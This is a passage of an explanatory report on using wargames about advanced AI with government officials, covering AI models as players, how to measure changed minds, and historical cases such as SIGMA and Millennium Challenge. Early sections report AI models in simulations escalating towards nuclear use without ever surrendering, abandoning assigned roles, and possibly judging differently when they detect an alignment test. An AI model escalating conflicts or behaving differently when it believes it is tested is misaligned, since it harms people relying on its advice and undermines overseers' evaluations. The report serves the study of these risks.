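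The models could choose actions ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. According to Slashdot's summary, none ever surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent, however badly it was losing. So an organiser can't assume that AI players will try a peaceful option just because it is on the list.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Panda and Reddie point to the models' training text, which they consider heavily skewed towards coercion and deterrence theory. League and Dawson suspect the objectives players are given, since their own players escalated to nuclear use only when Red had to settle the dispute on Red's terms. Their players could also make any move they could describe, while Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson acknowledge that they don't know which difference mattered. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that results from such abstract scenarios offer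 limited insight into real escalation.

League and Dawson's result rules out the claim that language models escalate in every game. It doesn't show that they are safe advisers, and a government that uses them in a crisis might well give them an objective.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared models with people in a simplified race between AI developers. Different models followed different strategies, but they tended towards extreme policies and varied less than the human players. If a ministry filled an AI race game with copies of one model, every player might race, while copies of another model might all hold back. Either result would be weak evidence of how officials would behave.

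AI players can still put human players under useful pressure. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* evaluated an off-the-shelf AI system that played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an Arctic crisis. The system produced coherent moves, including economic coercion and deniable operations, but was weak at modelling leaders' psychology, strategic culture and friction between institutions. Those weaknesses would matter in Two Moonshots, where much depends on why China launched its programme.

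Glenn Matlin has made the strongest case for limiting the use of language models in wargames. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no wargame using them should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Matlin is not claiming that the models are incompetent, since *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and took the view that AI was rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning.

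The central concern is that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. Matlin identifies five failures:

- decision laundering, which would include passing off somebody's preference as a finding of the game
- adjudication opacity, when nobody can see why a ruling went as it did
- role collapse, when a model stops acting as the character it should be playing
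- escalation through adjudication, when rulings push the crisis upwards
- failure of strategic imagination, when the game misses moves that a real adversary might make

Matlin thinks that ordinary benchmarks can't rule these out, and that the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) makes a similar demand in its title.

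Human wargames have influenced policy for generations without safety cases, and their referees can be opaque too. This is a good reason to ask for better records from human games, but a weaker reason to excuse AI-run ones, because an organiser can rerun a model hundreds of times and present the results as if they were hundreds of independent opinions.

For an exercise like Two Moonshots, a safety case should include the exact models and instructions, the reason for each ruling, the share of outcomes that change on a re-run or with a different model, and a comparison with human players. It should also address whether the models can tell they are being tested. They may behave differently if they can, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests.

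Organisers can use models to check a design without waiting for all this. They can have models play Version B 50 times overnight to look for unclear instructions, options nobody can use and rulings that always favour one side. The ministry should then fix the script and leave the models' policy choices out of its report.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Critics of neutral design can point out that every scenario rests on contested choices. By holding an exercise about AGI, organisers are already telling officials that the subject deserves two hours of their time.

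Every scenario makes assumptions, but a neutral design should not by itself favour one policy answer. Scenarios differ a great deal in how close they come to this. Organisers can check a script by asking informed advocates of speed, of restraint and of negotiation whether they would accept it as a fair setting for the argument. If one of them objects to a sentence, the organiser can change it or explain why it has to stay.

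Organisers should not let equal treatment of policy options make a briefing less accurate. Three columns of equal length suit Two Moonshots because informed people disagree about all three approaches. But if technical experts agreed that inspectors could not detect a large training run, the briefing should say so, even though this would weaken the case for negotiating.

### Whether an exercise about a grave danger should persuade

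Some organisers would reject neutrality even if they could achieve it. They might argue that if advanced AI could kill a great many people, an exercise that leaves officials unmoved has failed, just as a fire drill fails if nobody learns to leave the building.

An exercise can present good evidence that a danger from advanced AI is serious and still leave officials to choose the response. A fire drill can teach one response because people agree on what to do in a fire, but people who fear advanced AI disagree about the remedy. Some want everyone to slow down, while others want a country they trust to develop it first.

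If one group may use an exercise to persuade officials, others may too. A military AI office that sincerely believes the greatest danger is losing to China could use the same frightening scenario, narrow list of options and friendly referee. PolicyEd notes that games can be far more persuasive than models or computer simulations because players experience them, which makes games attractive to advocates on all sides.

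A drawback of neutral design is that some officials will leave less worried than the organisers think they should be. Organisers who can't accept that should advertise the session as advocacy and make their case in a talk before or after the exercise, where officials can argue back.

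## Measuring whether an exercise changed minds

Officials can dispute everything they hear in an exercise and still leave with a changed view of AI. Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after survey with a comparison group for an exercise on advanced AI. The nearest evidence comes from students, paintball players, online volunteers and the audience at a public talk.

### A nuclear war game and a folder of articles

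The closest study, *Education from inside the bunker*, used Defcon, a computer game in which players place missile silos and submarines and then destroy enemy cities while the screen counts the dead in millions. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned 141 students either to play for 60 to 75 minutes or to read from a folder of 15 news articles on nuclear dangers for 45 minutes. The students rated 12 statements about nuclear war and technology before and afterwards, and the analysis covers 139 of the students.

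On a scale from 12 to 60, readers became 3.8 points more negative about nuclear war and technology, and players became 2.9 points more negative. The researchers call the difference between the groups significant (p = 0.03), but the test statistic they report (F = 2.04) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16. The study is therefore not good evidence that reading had more effect than playing.

Some of the change may have come from the survey's wording, because the researchers reworded every statement for the second round so that students would not simply repeat their answers. One statement, about supplying nuclear power plants to other countries, accounts for two-fifths of the readers' total change. Readers also reported worrying less about nuclear war but feeling more depressed by the thought of it, which the rewording explains more easily than a change of opinion does.

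Players thought a nuclear war in the next ten years was slightly less likely after the game (2.88 to 2.76 on a five-point scale), while readers thought it was slightly more likely (2.92 to 3.15). Waddington and colleagues suggest that the game made nuclear war look so catastrophic that players expected governments to prevent it. Their explanation is a guess, and with 12 statements tested, one or two differences of this size could be chance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that acting out a disaster always makes it seem more likely.

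The statement closest to enthusiasm for capabilities was that Canada and the United States must produce as many nuclear weapons as possible. Scores rose from 1.66 to 2.07 among readers and from 1.90 to 2.40 among players, but the direction of the scoring is unclear. The researchers' description implies that higher scores mean more opposition, which would mean that most students began by wanting as many weapons as possible. That is hard to believe. If higher scores mean agreement instead, both groups moved slightly towards wanting more weapons.

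Senior officials know more than students do, and they discuss a crisis with colleagues instead of playing alone. Students who often played video games changed by half a point after Defcon, compared with 4.5 points for those who seldom did, so officers who wargame regularly may also change their views little. This is tentative, because only 13 of the Defcon players seldom played video games. The comparison with articles probably applies better to officials. If an exercise makes them keener on AI, a written briefing on the same subject might do so too, in which case cancelling the exercise would not remove the problem.

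Waddington and colleagues also interviewed 20 players, several of whom worried about the game's effect on other people, mainly children. One imagined that children would "get all excited because of it". The forum commenter had a similar worry about military officers. People often believe that others are more easily influenced than they are, so such worries are weak evidence until someone measures the effect.

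### Paintball players and a Harvard audience

Gilmore's (2015) master's thesis, *Gaming and Aggressive Tendencies*, came closer to the question about military force but had a much weaker design. Gilmore surveyed 40 people at a paintball centre in Missouri before and after they played, using 11 questions on US foreign policy. Each question had four answers, ranging from passive to extremely aggressive.

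Only one answer changed significantly. Players moved from 2.08 to 2.53 on how the United States should respond to the Arab Spring, which mostly meant preferring sanctions to diplomacy. If paintball had no effect and the 11 questions were independent, there would still be a 43 per cent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Average support for drone strikes and an overseas military presence fell slightly.

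The players had chosen to be there, 37 of the 40 were men, and most had played before. Gilmore had no comparison group and reworded the questions between surveys. Paintball is also a physical contest with no policy content, while an AI exercise is almost entirely policy discussion. The thesis therefore provides almost no evidence for or against an effect on officials, and it does not support the claim that wargames make people aggressive.

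In the Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after an hour-long event about AI, rather than an exercise. Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin raised counterarguments. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

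The average combines very different results for newcomers and experts. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, and none of them lowered theirs. The average estimate among the ten self-described experts fell by 4 points, although only two of them changed their estimates. The two groups had started with similar estimates. Confidence also rose, most among newcomers.

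This pattern plausibly carries over to officials. Even a senior finance official is a newcomer if they have never worked on AI, and may leave a two-hour session with a new opinion and more confidence in it. A director of AI policy will probably move less. But Kestin and Soares's audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares also had no comparison group and did not question attendees again later.

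### Imagining an event can make it seem likelier

Psychologists have tested a narrower version of the problem since the 1970s. Lee Ross and colleagues (1977) gave people real patients' case histories and asked them to explain why the patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide. People who had written an explanation thought the event was more likely, even when they knew the researchers had invented the event. In experiments by John Carroll (1978), people who imagined Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election then thought that candidate was more likely to win.

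Imagining something can also influence behaviour. Larry Gregory and colleagues (1982) asked some householders in Arizona to imagine themselves enjoying cable television and gave others ordinary information about it. About 47 per cent of those who had imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of the others.

The effect can also reverse. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) found that people who tried to imagine catching a disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. A confusing AI scenario might therefore make takeoff seem less likely, and a clear, detailed one more likely, regardless of the evidence.

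Most of these people were students or members of the public, but expertise may not offer much protection. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They found so many of the scenarios plausible that their probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who are usually better forecasters, were especially prone to this. Officials who take every scenario seriously, as facilitators ask, may therefore raise their estimates the most.

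Research on scenario planning in business is more encouraging. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. Wider ranges are usually an improvement because people tend to be overconfident. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with working experts who judged long-range investments. A single scenario raised or lowered experts' opinion of an investment, depending on how well it did in that scenario. Experts who used several scenarios tended to prefer more flexible options.

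These experts resemble officials more than students do, because they were judging the kind of decision they make at work. If the findings carry over, a set of contrasting futures should make officials more willing to keep their options open. A session with a single scenario about a Chinese AGI programme would instead make them value whatever helps in that scenario, including faster American development. But investments are easier to judge than AGI and arouse less national feeling.

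### Making a distant risk feel close

The largest experiments tested whether a vivid personal story changes what people want done. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (*The As-If Machine*, 2026) built an AI system that helps people write about their own lives in a possible future. One experiment, with 1,007 American adults, was about cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers randomly assigned people to write with the system for six or seven minutes, to read an expert's story on the same subject, or to use the system to write about something unrelated.

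| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More support for the policy, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

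The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.5 would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 69 per cent of it.

The stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but they raised support for the policy much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had settled opinions on science funding. In the science funding experiment, the stories had almost no effect on the policy views of people who knew the subject well. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two experiments also differed in other ways, including their policy questions.

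If this is right, officials who have not yet formed a view on AI policy are the most open to influence. For many officials, AGI is probably like satellite security, a topic on which they have no settled view, but it is probably more like science funding for those who have argued about it for years. People in the satellite experiment also became more willing to spend money on the weakness they had just written about, much as players in RAND's sessions asked for whatever they had lacked in the crisis.

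These results apply only partly to government exercises. The writers imagined their own bank cards and phones failing, while an official in an exercise plays a minister and hears colleagues object. In the science experiment, the comparison story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, not about funding cuts, so the difference between writing and reading partly reflects different content. Some writers rejected the satellite attack as "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and sceptical officials may react the same way. All the measurements were taken straight after the task, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted.

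### What AI exercises have measured

The published record on AI exercises is mostly what players said and facilitators noticed, though RAND may have collected survey answers it has not released.

The team behind Intelligence Rising has promised an evaluation of the game's participants, but it does not appear to have come out by December 2026. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues referred to a forthcoming evaluation by Mani and colleagues. In the journal version, published in February 2025, they reported that evaluations with participants "have been conducted" and that a paper discussing them was still to come.

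Even a simple survey of players would be useful, because it would show what they thought they had learned. Facilitators can report that a team talked more about catastrophe in turn five than in turn one, but not whether its members still believed any of what they had said after the exercise ended. Without a comparison group, however, a survey could not show that the exercise had changed their minds.

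### Questions to ask officials

A usable survey can take just five minutes to complete. This one is for American officials and could accompany either version of the rewritten Two Moonshots scenario. It should define AGI in one sentence at the top.

| Subject | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How likely is it that any company or government will have AGI by the end of 2029? | 0 to 100 per cent |
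| Speed | Should the government try to make American AI development slower or faster? | Seven points, from much slower to much faster |
| Military use | Over the next two years, should the armed forces rely on advanced AI less or more than they do now? | Seven points, from much less to much more |
| Safeguards | Should government testers be able to delay a powerful new AI system, even if competitors catch up? | Seven points, from strongly oppose to strongly support |
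| Cooperation | Should the United States agree limits on AI with China if inspectors could check most sites but not all? | Seven points, from strongly oppose to strongly support |
| Fact or fiction | As far as you know, has China announced a programme to reach AGI within a year? | Yes, no, don't know |

The last question checks whether officials remember part of the script as real news. Someone who answers "no" before the exercise and "yes" three months later may have confused the script with news, unless China has made such an announcement in the meantime.

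The safeguards and cooperation questions each mention a trade-off, because nearly everyone supports safety and cooperation when they don't have to give anything up for them. Including a trade-off also leaves room for officials' answers to change. Before the Harvard talk, 93 per cent of respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase except in how strongly they agreed. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

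The conditions stated in a question also affect the answers. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside intervention. That is a reasonable thing to ask about, but someone who expects governments to step in might give a much lower figure without the assumption. Organisers should use exactly the same wording every time. The Defcon and paintball researchers changed theirs to stop people repeating themselves, so it is impossible to tell whether answers changed because of the new wording or because people changed their minds.

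The report should present the answers to each question separately, because an official can come to want both faster development and stricter safeguards, and a single "enthusiasm" score would hide that. Organisers should also name one main question before the first session, presumably the one on speed. If they test all five opinion questions and announce whichever one changed, they have up to a 23 per cent chance of reporting a change when no opinions changed.

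### When to ask, and whom to compare

Officials should answer for themselves, not in their roles, on three occasions:

1. About a week before the session, when they have not seen the scenario.
2. At the end of the session, after the debrief, since that is the state in which they return to work.
3. Three months later, by email.

Organisers can also ask the speed question just before the debrief to see whether the debrief corrects a slant. Asking people about AI in advance may start them thinking about it, but this affects both versions equally, so the comparison is still valid.

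The organiser should assign the two versions to sessions at random, after officials have accepted their invitations, so that nobody can choose the version that suits them. Random assignment also helps separate the effect of the version from the effect of outside news. If a Chinese company releases an impressive model in the second month, officials who played either version will hear about it.

Comparing two versions of an exercise shows whether the briefing and the options influence officials, but not whether taking part does, because both groups took part. To test that, the organiser can invite more people than the first sessions can hold and draw lots to decide who plays now and who plays in four months. Those who are waiting answer the same three surveys before their own session. This is easier for a ministry to accept than excluding half its senior staff, because everyone eventually plays.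 A third group could read the briefing as a memo, to test whether playing has any effect beyond that of reading.

Senior officials may not want a written record of their views on China, so each can choose a code that links their three surveys, and someone outside the ministry can hold the answers and publish only averages. Some officials will still drop out. At Harvard, 129 people completed the survey before the talk, but only 89 of them could be matched with a survey taken about an hour later. Organizers should report how many people from each version did not reply, because those who disliked an exercise may be the least likely to answer an email about it.

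### How many officials the test needs

Suppose the organiser wants to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two versions. If the standard deviation on the speed question is 1.5 points, that is a difference of 0.45 points on the seven-point scale. The average would differ by that much if 45 in every 100 officials answered one point closer to "much faster" after one version than after the other, and the rest didn't change.

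Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power). The number of people needed for each version is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3², or about 175. Comparing two versions takes about 350 people, or 27 sessions of 13.

That calculation assumes that officials' answers are independent, but people who spend two hours around a table influence one another. If one persuasive general wins over a group of 13, their changed answers are partly the result of one event. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between sessions. If it is 0.1, the organiser has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (13 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.2, which raises it to about 770 people.

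Adjusting for participants' answers to a survey taken before the session can reduce the number of participants needed, because someone who favoured speed beforehand will probably favour it afterwards. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves the required sample.

| Assumptions | People | Sessions of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Players do not influence each other | 350 | 27 |
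| Intraclass correlation of 0.1 | 770 | 59 |
| The same, allowing for earlier answers | 390 | 30 |
| The same, and 30 per cent do not answer the last survey | 460 | 36 |

These correlations are assumptions, and nobody has published measured ones for AI exercises. An organiser could estimate them from the first ten sessions and then adjust the plan. Adding a comparison group that waits or reads a memo would require more participants.

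Few ministries could run even 30 sessions, but RAND ran 52 in the year to October 2025. At that pace, the 59-session test would take about 14 months and the 30-session test about seven, plus three months for the last survey. RAND would have to stop adjusting the script between sessions and use one scenario for most of the year, which is a real drawback for a programme meant to explore many crises.

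Recruiting players is difficult even when they don't need to be senior officials. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes an online game about nuclear escalation from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The team put the game online partly to get enough sessions for statistical tests. A session needed only three players and the game's audience was in the thousands, yet people complained of waiting several minutes for anyone else to appear. Staff took turns at "play duty" to fill empty seats, and most of the sessions used for research had paid players.

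### Counting group decisions

If evaluators skip the surveys and compare only what the groups recommend, even a large difference between versions may be due to chance when there are few groups. Suppose six groups play each version, and five of the six recommend speeding up after Version A but only one of six after Version B. If the version made no difference and six of the 12 groups were going to favour speed anyway, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8 per cent of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.08). For a split of six out of six against one out of six, the figure would be about 1.5 per cent.

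With a p-value of 0.08, the versions may still have had different effects. Five against one would justify running more sessions and looking closely at the briefing, but not announcing that the script had swayed anyone. RAND's Two Moonshots report covers six sessions, so if RAND had split them equally between two scripts, even three against none would have had a p-value of 0.1.

### What one ministry can do

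If a ministry runs four sessions, two of each version, with 52 players in total, and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, it could reliably detect only a difference larger than one standard deviation. That is about twice the effect of the satellite stories on policy views. Finding no significant change would therefore not show that the exercise was harmless.

A small organiser should still ask the questions, because organisers who use the same wording can pool the answers they collect. Answers from even four sessions can reveal a serious problem, such as a third of players believing three months later that China has announced the fictional programme.

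Before any official plays, the ministry can run an easier test by asking 350 junior civil servants to each read one of the two briefings alone, choose from its list of options and answer the survey. Because they do not meet, they cannot influence one another, and 350 people are enough to detect a difference of 0.3. The test leaves out the discussion, and its participants are less senior than the real players, so it cannot show that a script is neutral. But if one briefing moves readers sharply towards faster development and the other does not, the organiser can find out which sentences are responsible before senior officials hear them.

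## What happens to the results after the exercise

Results usually pass through several people before anyone acts on them. A note-taker records part of what players said, analysts turn the notes into an after-action report, and staff cut the report down to a briefing for a minister. At each step somebody can drop a caveat or a disagreement.

Lessons may also reach only people who have no power to act on them, or someone may quote a group's discussion as a forecast. This has already happened to CIGI's AI workshop in Ottawa, when an outside summary reduced a range of futures to the most urgent one. A leak of favourable results can also mislead, even if accurate. If an agency plays four games and leaks only the one in which its favoured system won, readers will think the system did better than it did.

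Results last in players' memories as well as in written reports. Senior decision-makers often rely on lessons from games they once took part in, according to PolicyEd. If a player remembers the wrong lesson, a carefully worded report can't correct that memory.

### The US Naval War College between the wars

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College spent much of their time on wargames. Each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the plan for a possible war with Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in that war, said in 1960 that students had played it out so often that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise", though the attack on Pearl Harbor seems to contradict this.

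In essays for the Hoover Institution, two historians give different accounts of how the games mattered. Norman Friedman writes that an evaluator's comments after the Big Game of 1933 led the navy's most senior officer to change the strategy for fighting Japan, and that the navy followed the new strategy in 1943–45. Jacquelyn Schneider writes that the navy often overlooked or dismissed the games. In Schneider's view, their influence came from training a generation of officers who later built the navy's campaigns and arsenal.

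Both can be true. Friedman also notes that only people who had completed the games could join the War Plans Division, so those who read the game reports had taken part in games themselves.

Friedman can point to a particular game, comment and decision, which is fairly strong evidence that the games changed the war plan. There is weaker evidence that they helped win the war. The navy's summary of Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, calls their contribution "enormous, and perhaps decisive", but American shipyards and codebreakers contributed too. Friedman offers a rough comparison with Britain, whose naval students heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game, and whose record in the air was less distinguished. But the Royal Air Force controlled Britain's naval aircraft for most of that period, which may explain the difference better than the students' limited training does.

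The college also has a historical parallel to the worry about excited officers. Its scenarios included many aircraft, and the games gave many students their first chance to think seriously about aviation. William Halsey arrived as a destroyer specialist, left wanting to train in aviation, and became a successful carrier commander. We can't tell how much the games changed Halsey's mind, but if they did, the navy benefited.

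These officers had months of play and long careers in one organisation. Without that continuity, lessons can disappear within a few years. In 1999, General Anthony Zinni of US Central Command held a game called Desert Crossing about what would follow if a hostile government collapsed after an American invasion. It showed that agencies needed to plan together before the fighting began. But *Do Wargames Impact Deterrence?* (Appleget, Kline and Wirtz, 2018) reports that almost nobody who had played was still at the command when the invasion of Iraq began in 2003. An AI exercise faces the same problem whenever officials change posts, and a new government can replace most of the senior players at once.

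### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

The Pentagon's SIGMA games, played from 1962 to 1967, examined how a war in Vietnam might go. According to *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024), the games repeatedly indicated that bombing the North would lead to a long and costly war, but the United States bombed it anyway.

Harold Ford, a CIA officer, attended the game of April 1964. According to his *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, the game ended without a decision. North Vietnam had absorbed heavy bombing and was still increasing its pressure on the South. The US team could widen the war and risk bringing in China, or begin to back out and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, was furious and said somebody had rigged the game. Ford knew of no effect the game had on planning, and the later air campaign somewhat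 resembled the US team's approach.

Senior officials played a second version in September, with a similarly depressing outcome, and policy still did not change. So the rank of the April players, who were mostly middle-ranking officers, doesn't seem to explain that game's lack of effect. Ford thinks senior officials trusted their own estimates more than the intelligence agencies' judgements. They also cared more about America's position in the world than about Vietnam itself. An official who thought withdrawal would ruin American credibility could accept the game's result and still want to fight.

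Some officials did take notice of the results. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked in 1964 why the government was considering air strikes when a recent game had shown they were ineffective. Schneider and Ganz report that Ball and John McCone, the director of the CIA, both recorded that the games had made them less confident in bombing and escalation.

Ford's account complicates both cases. Ball had studied the limited effects of Allied bombing on Germany, and a separate interagency study had confirmed his doubts about Vietnam, so the game probably gave him another argument more than it changed his mind. McCone believed that any bombing should be sudden and large-scale, and objected in April 1965 that the planned strikes were too modest. An official could conclude from SIGMA either that bombing would not work or that the United States should bomb harder.

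There is good evidence that the games failed to change policy, because the decision went the other way and a participant's account agrees with later archival work. Why they failed is less certain. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to President Johnson, but Johnson could have heard about them in an unrecorded conversation.

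Kempster's *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) treats one of the games as a prediction. But people tend to remember the games that came true, and nobody in 1964 could have known that this would be one of them. Two of the CIA's participants in the April game told McCone within days that they thought it unrealistic in many respects. The opposite mistake is to treat a game as proof at the time it is played. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* describes Japanese games before the Second World War as increasingly deterministic, with officers using what happened in them as evidence. People could make either mistake with an AI exercise that ends in a Chinese victory or a rogue AI.

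### Millennium Challenge 2002

What happened to Millennium Challenge's results is as instructive as the well-known changes to its rules. The exercise cost $250 million and tested new American concepts for fighting a rapid war. The opposing side, led by retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means. It defeated a simulated US naval group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

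Van Riper described what happened next in a dissenting report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The controllers ruled that only four US ships had sunk, none of them a major warship. They based the figure on how many ships the US side needed to carry on. Later the exercise director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's forces, so the US side no longer faced an opponent who could adapt.

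The official analysis plan defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the main concept. Almost any result would have met that definition. A sponsor of an AI exercise can avoid this by writing down beforehand which results would count against its current policy.

Van Riper had an obvious grievance, but the report concedes that an expert removed one ship from the list of losses after learning that a software fault had stopped American missiles from intercepting some attacks. It also rates several of the exercise's faults as minor.

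There is little public evidence of what the exercise changed. The National Security Archive quotes a journalist's judgement that the findings foreshadowed American difficulties in Iraq, but a warning that proves right may still have had no effect. OODA Loop reported that Van Riper called on the responsible command to say publicly how the exercise had influenced military thinking. The government did not declassify the dissenting report until 2024, so for more than two decades outsiders could not compare it with the official version.

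### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

Dark Winter often appeals as an example to people who want an exercise to change policy. In June 2001, former senior officials played the US National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack. The organisers meant to shock influential people in Washington, according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school they later joined. After the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Cheney watched tapes of the exercise and asked for a briefing. The magazine reports that the government ordered new vaccine "within the week".

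The government had already ordered some smallpox vaccine, however. CIDRAP's *Acambis wins new contract to supply 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine* reports that Acambis won a contract in September 2000, nine months before the exercise, to supply 40 million doses by 2004. After 11 September 2001, officials raised the order to 54 million doses and moved delivery forward to the end of 2002. A further contract brought the total to 209 million.

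The exercise may have helped speed up or enlarge the purchase. But the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that followed would have given any government a reason to buy vaccine. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) links the change in smallpox policy to the events of 2001, and notes that there is little information about how top officials made their decisions. So there is good evidence that Dark Winter reached a very senior official, but only weak evidence that it caused the purchase.

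With more vaccine available, the government also had to decide whom to vaccinate. Cheney reportedly favoured vaccinating widely before any attack, though the vaccine can occasionally kill. The government's expert advisers recommended against vaccinating the general public, and their chair suggested vaccinating up to 20,000 emergency workers. Nobody has shown that the exercise shaped Cheney's view, but a vivid briefing for one powerful person could easily have more influence than the experts who weigh the side effects.

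The vaccine shortage was written into the script. Players had to assume that 12 million doses were available and that only about a fifth of Americans were still immune, according to CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*. The real stockpile was also small, at about 15 million doses, so the script pointed to a genuine problem. But the organisers' own page, the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, now states that the inputs behind the modelling were fictional, so the projected million deaths are not a real estimate.

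### Pandemic games before COVID-19

Health officials and researchers around the world rehearsed pandemics for years before COVID-19, but often failed to apply what they had learned. In a collection of short essays in War Room (2020), from early in the pandemic, the game designer Ed McGrady describes games meant to improve communication within and between the US health department and its disease control agency, the CDC. Both had struggled to communicate during the 2001 anthrax attacks. He writes that the same problems returned with COVID-19.

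McGrady's explanation is that the wrong people learned the lessons. The games trained skilled emergency managers, who were confused and frustrated when politicians took charge of a real crisis. This is plausible, but it is one designer's recollection. McGrady doesn't list the games' recommendations, so readers can't tell which ones the agencies forgot, rejected or could not afford.

A better-known exercise, Event 201, simulated a pandemic in October 2019. Ken Gilliam of the US Army War College notes in the same collection that almost none of its players held a government post with the power to decide. The exercise is therefore a poor example of a government ignoring a warning.

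Rex Brynen, a political scientist, describes a more promising arrangement from January 2020. Canada's agriculture department ran quick, cheap games about African swine fever, a deadly pig disease. Senior leaders supported the games, and the department used the results in its wider policy work. At least somebody was responsible for using the results, although this doesn't show that the games made Canada's pigs safer.

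In the same collection, Downes-Martin proposes that organisers first run the exercise with senior officials' trusted staff, who can persuade their bosses to take the subject seriously. The opposing team would represent people who could damage those bosses if the government performed badly. This would probably get the officials' attention, but it would also appeal to their fear of blame. An official who fears blame for falling behind China may want something quite different from one who fears blame for an accident.

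### How a game can influence rivals

Officials in other countries may learn from an exercise too. Appleget and colleagues argue that news of a wargame can signal a government's interest in a new technology, even one that nobody has built, for three reasons:

- Games cost something. The money is small by military standards, but expert staff can run only so many games, so the choice of subject shows what an organisation considers important.
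- Games can show what weapons a country may want and how it might use them.
- Games are vivid. A single account combines technology, tactics and intentions that an intelligence service would otherwise have to piece together.

A rival may try to counter a technology that exists only in the game. Governments can also invent games to deceive a rival, though they risk misleading their own officials.

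Appleget and colleagues find no clear evidence that a wargame has deterred a specific action. In a US exercise in 1932, Admiral Harry Yarnell launched a surprise mock attack on Pearl Harbor on a Sunday with 152 carrier aircraft. The American defenders made little use of the lesson, but Japanese observers had watched, and their reports may have influenced a 1936 Japanese study that recommended opening a war with a surprise air attack there. In the 1970s and 1980s, intelligence about Warsaw Pact exercises helped inspire the Pentagon's ideas about how new technology would transform war. Both cases involved military exercises, which are a stronger signal than a think tank's game.

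The argument applies to published AI exercises that name China. A Chinese analyst who reads RAND's Two Moonshots report will learn that players often wanted more investment in American AI when they believed China was racing. The analyst could reasonably advise Beijing to expect American AI development to speed up, and to speed up its own first. The same analyst could learn from Robot Insurgency that players who suspected China considered moving first around Taiwan, but also that all four groups wanted China's help against a rogue AI. If vivid and threatening information attracts more attention, the passage about Taiwan may matter more.

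This is an inference from an argument about military games, not evidence of how Beijing has reacted. An analyst who treats a game as a preview of policy may also be wrong. Schneider and Ganz pointed out in 2024 that well-publicised games about Taiwan had not led the United States to increase its munitions stocks or change its commitments to the island.

Organisers can reduce the risk that Beijing misreads a published report by stating that they invented the Chinese programme, saying how many players were serving officials, and giving cooperative responses as much space as aggressive ones. They can put specific weaknesses in a restricted annex. A China specialist should also read the draft as an analyst in Beijing would, and mark any sentence that looks like a statement of American plans. Keeping every exercise secret would not remove the risk, because more participants mean more chances of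 a leak, and a leaked fragment may omit the part about cooperation. Calling China "Country A" would not help either, because readers would still recognise it.

### Whether an AI exercise has changed policy

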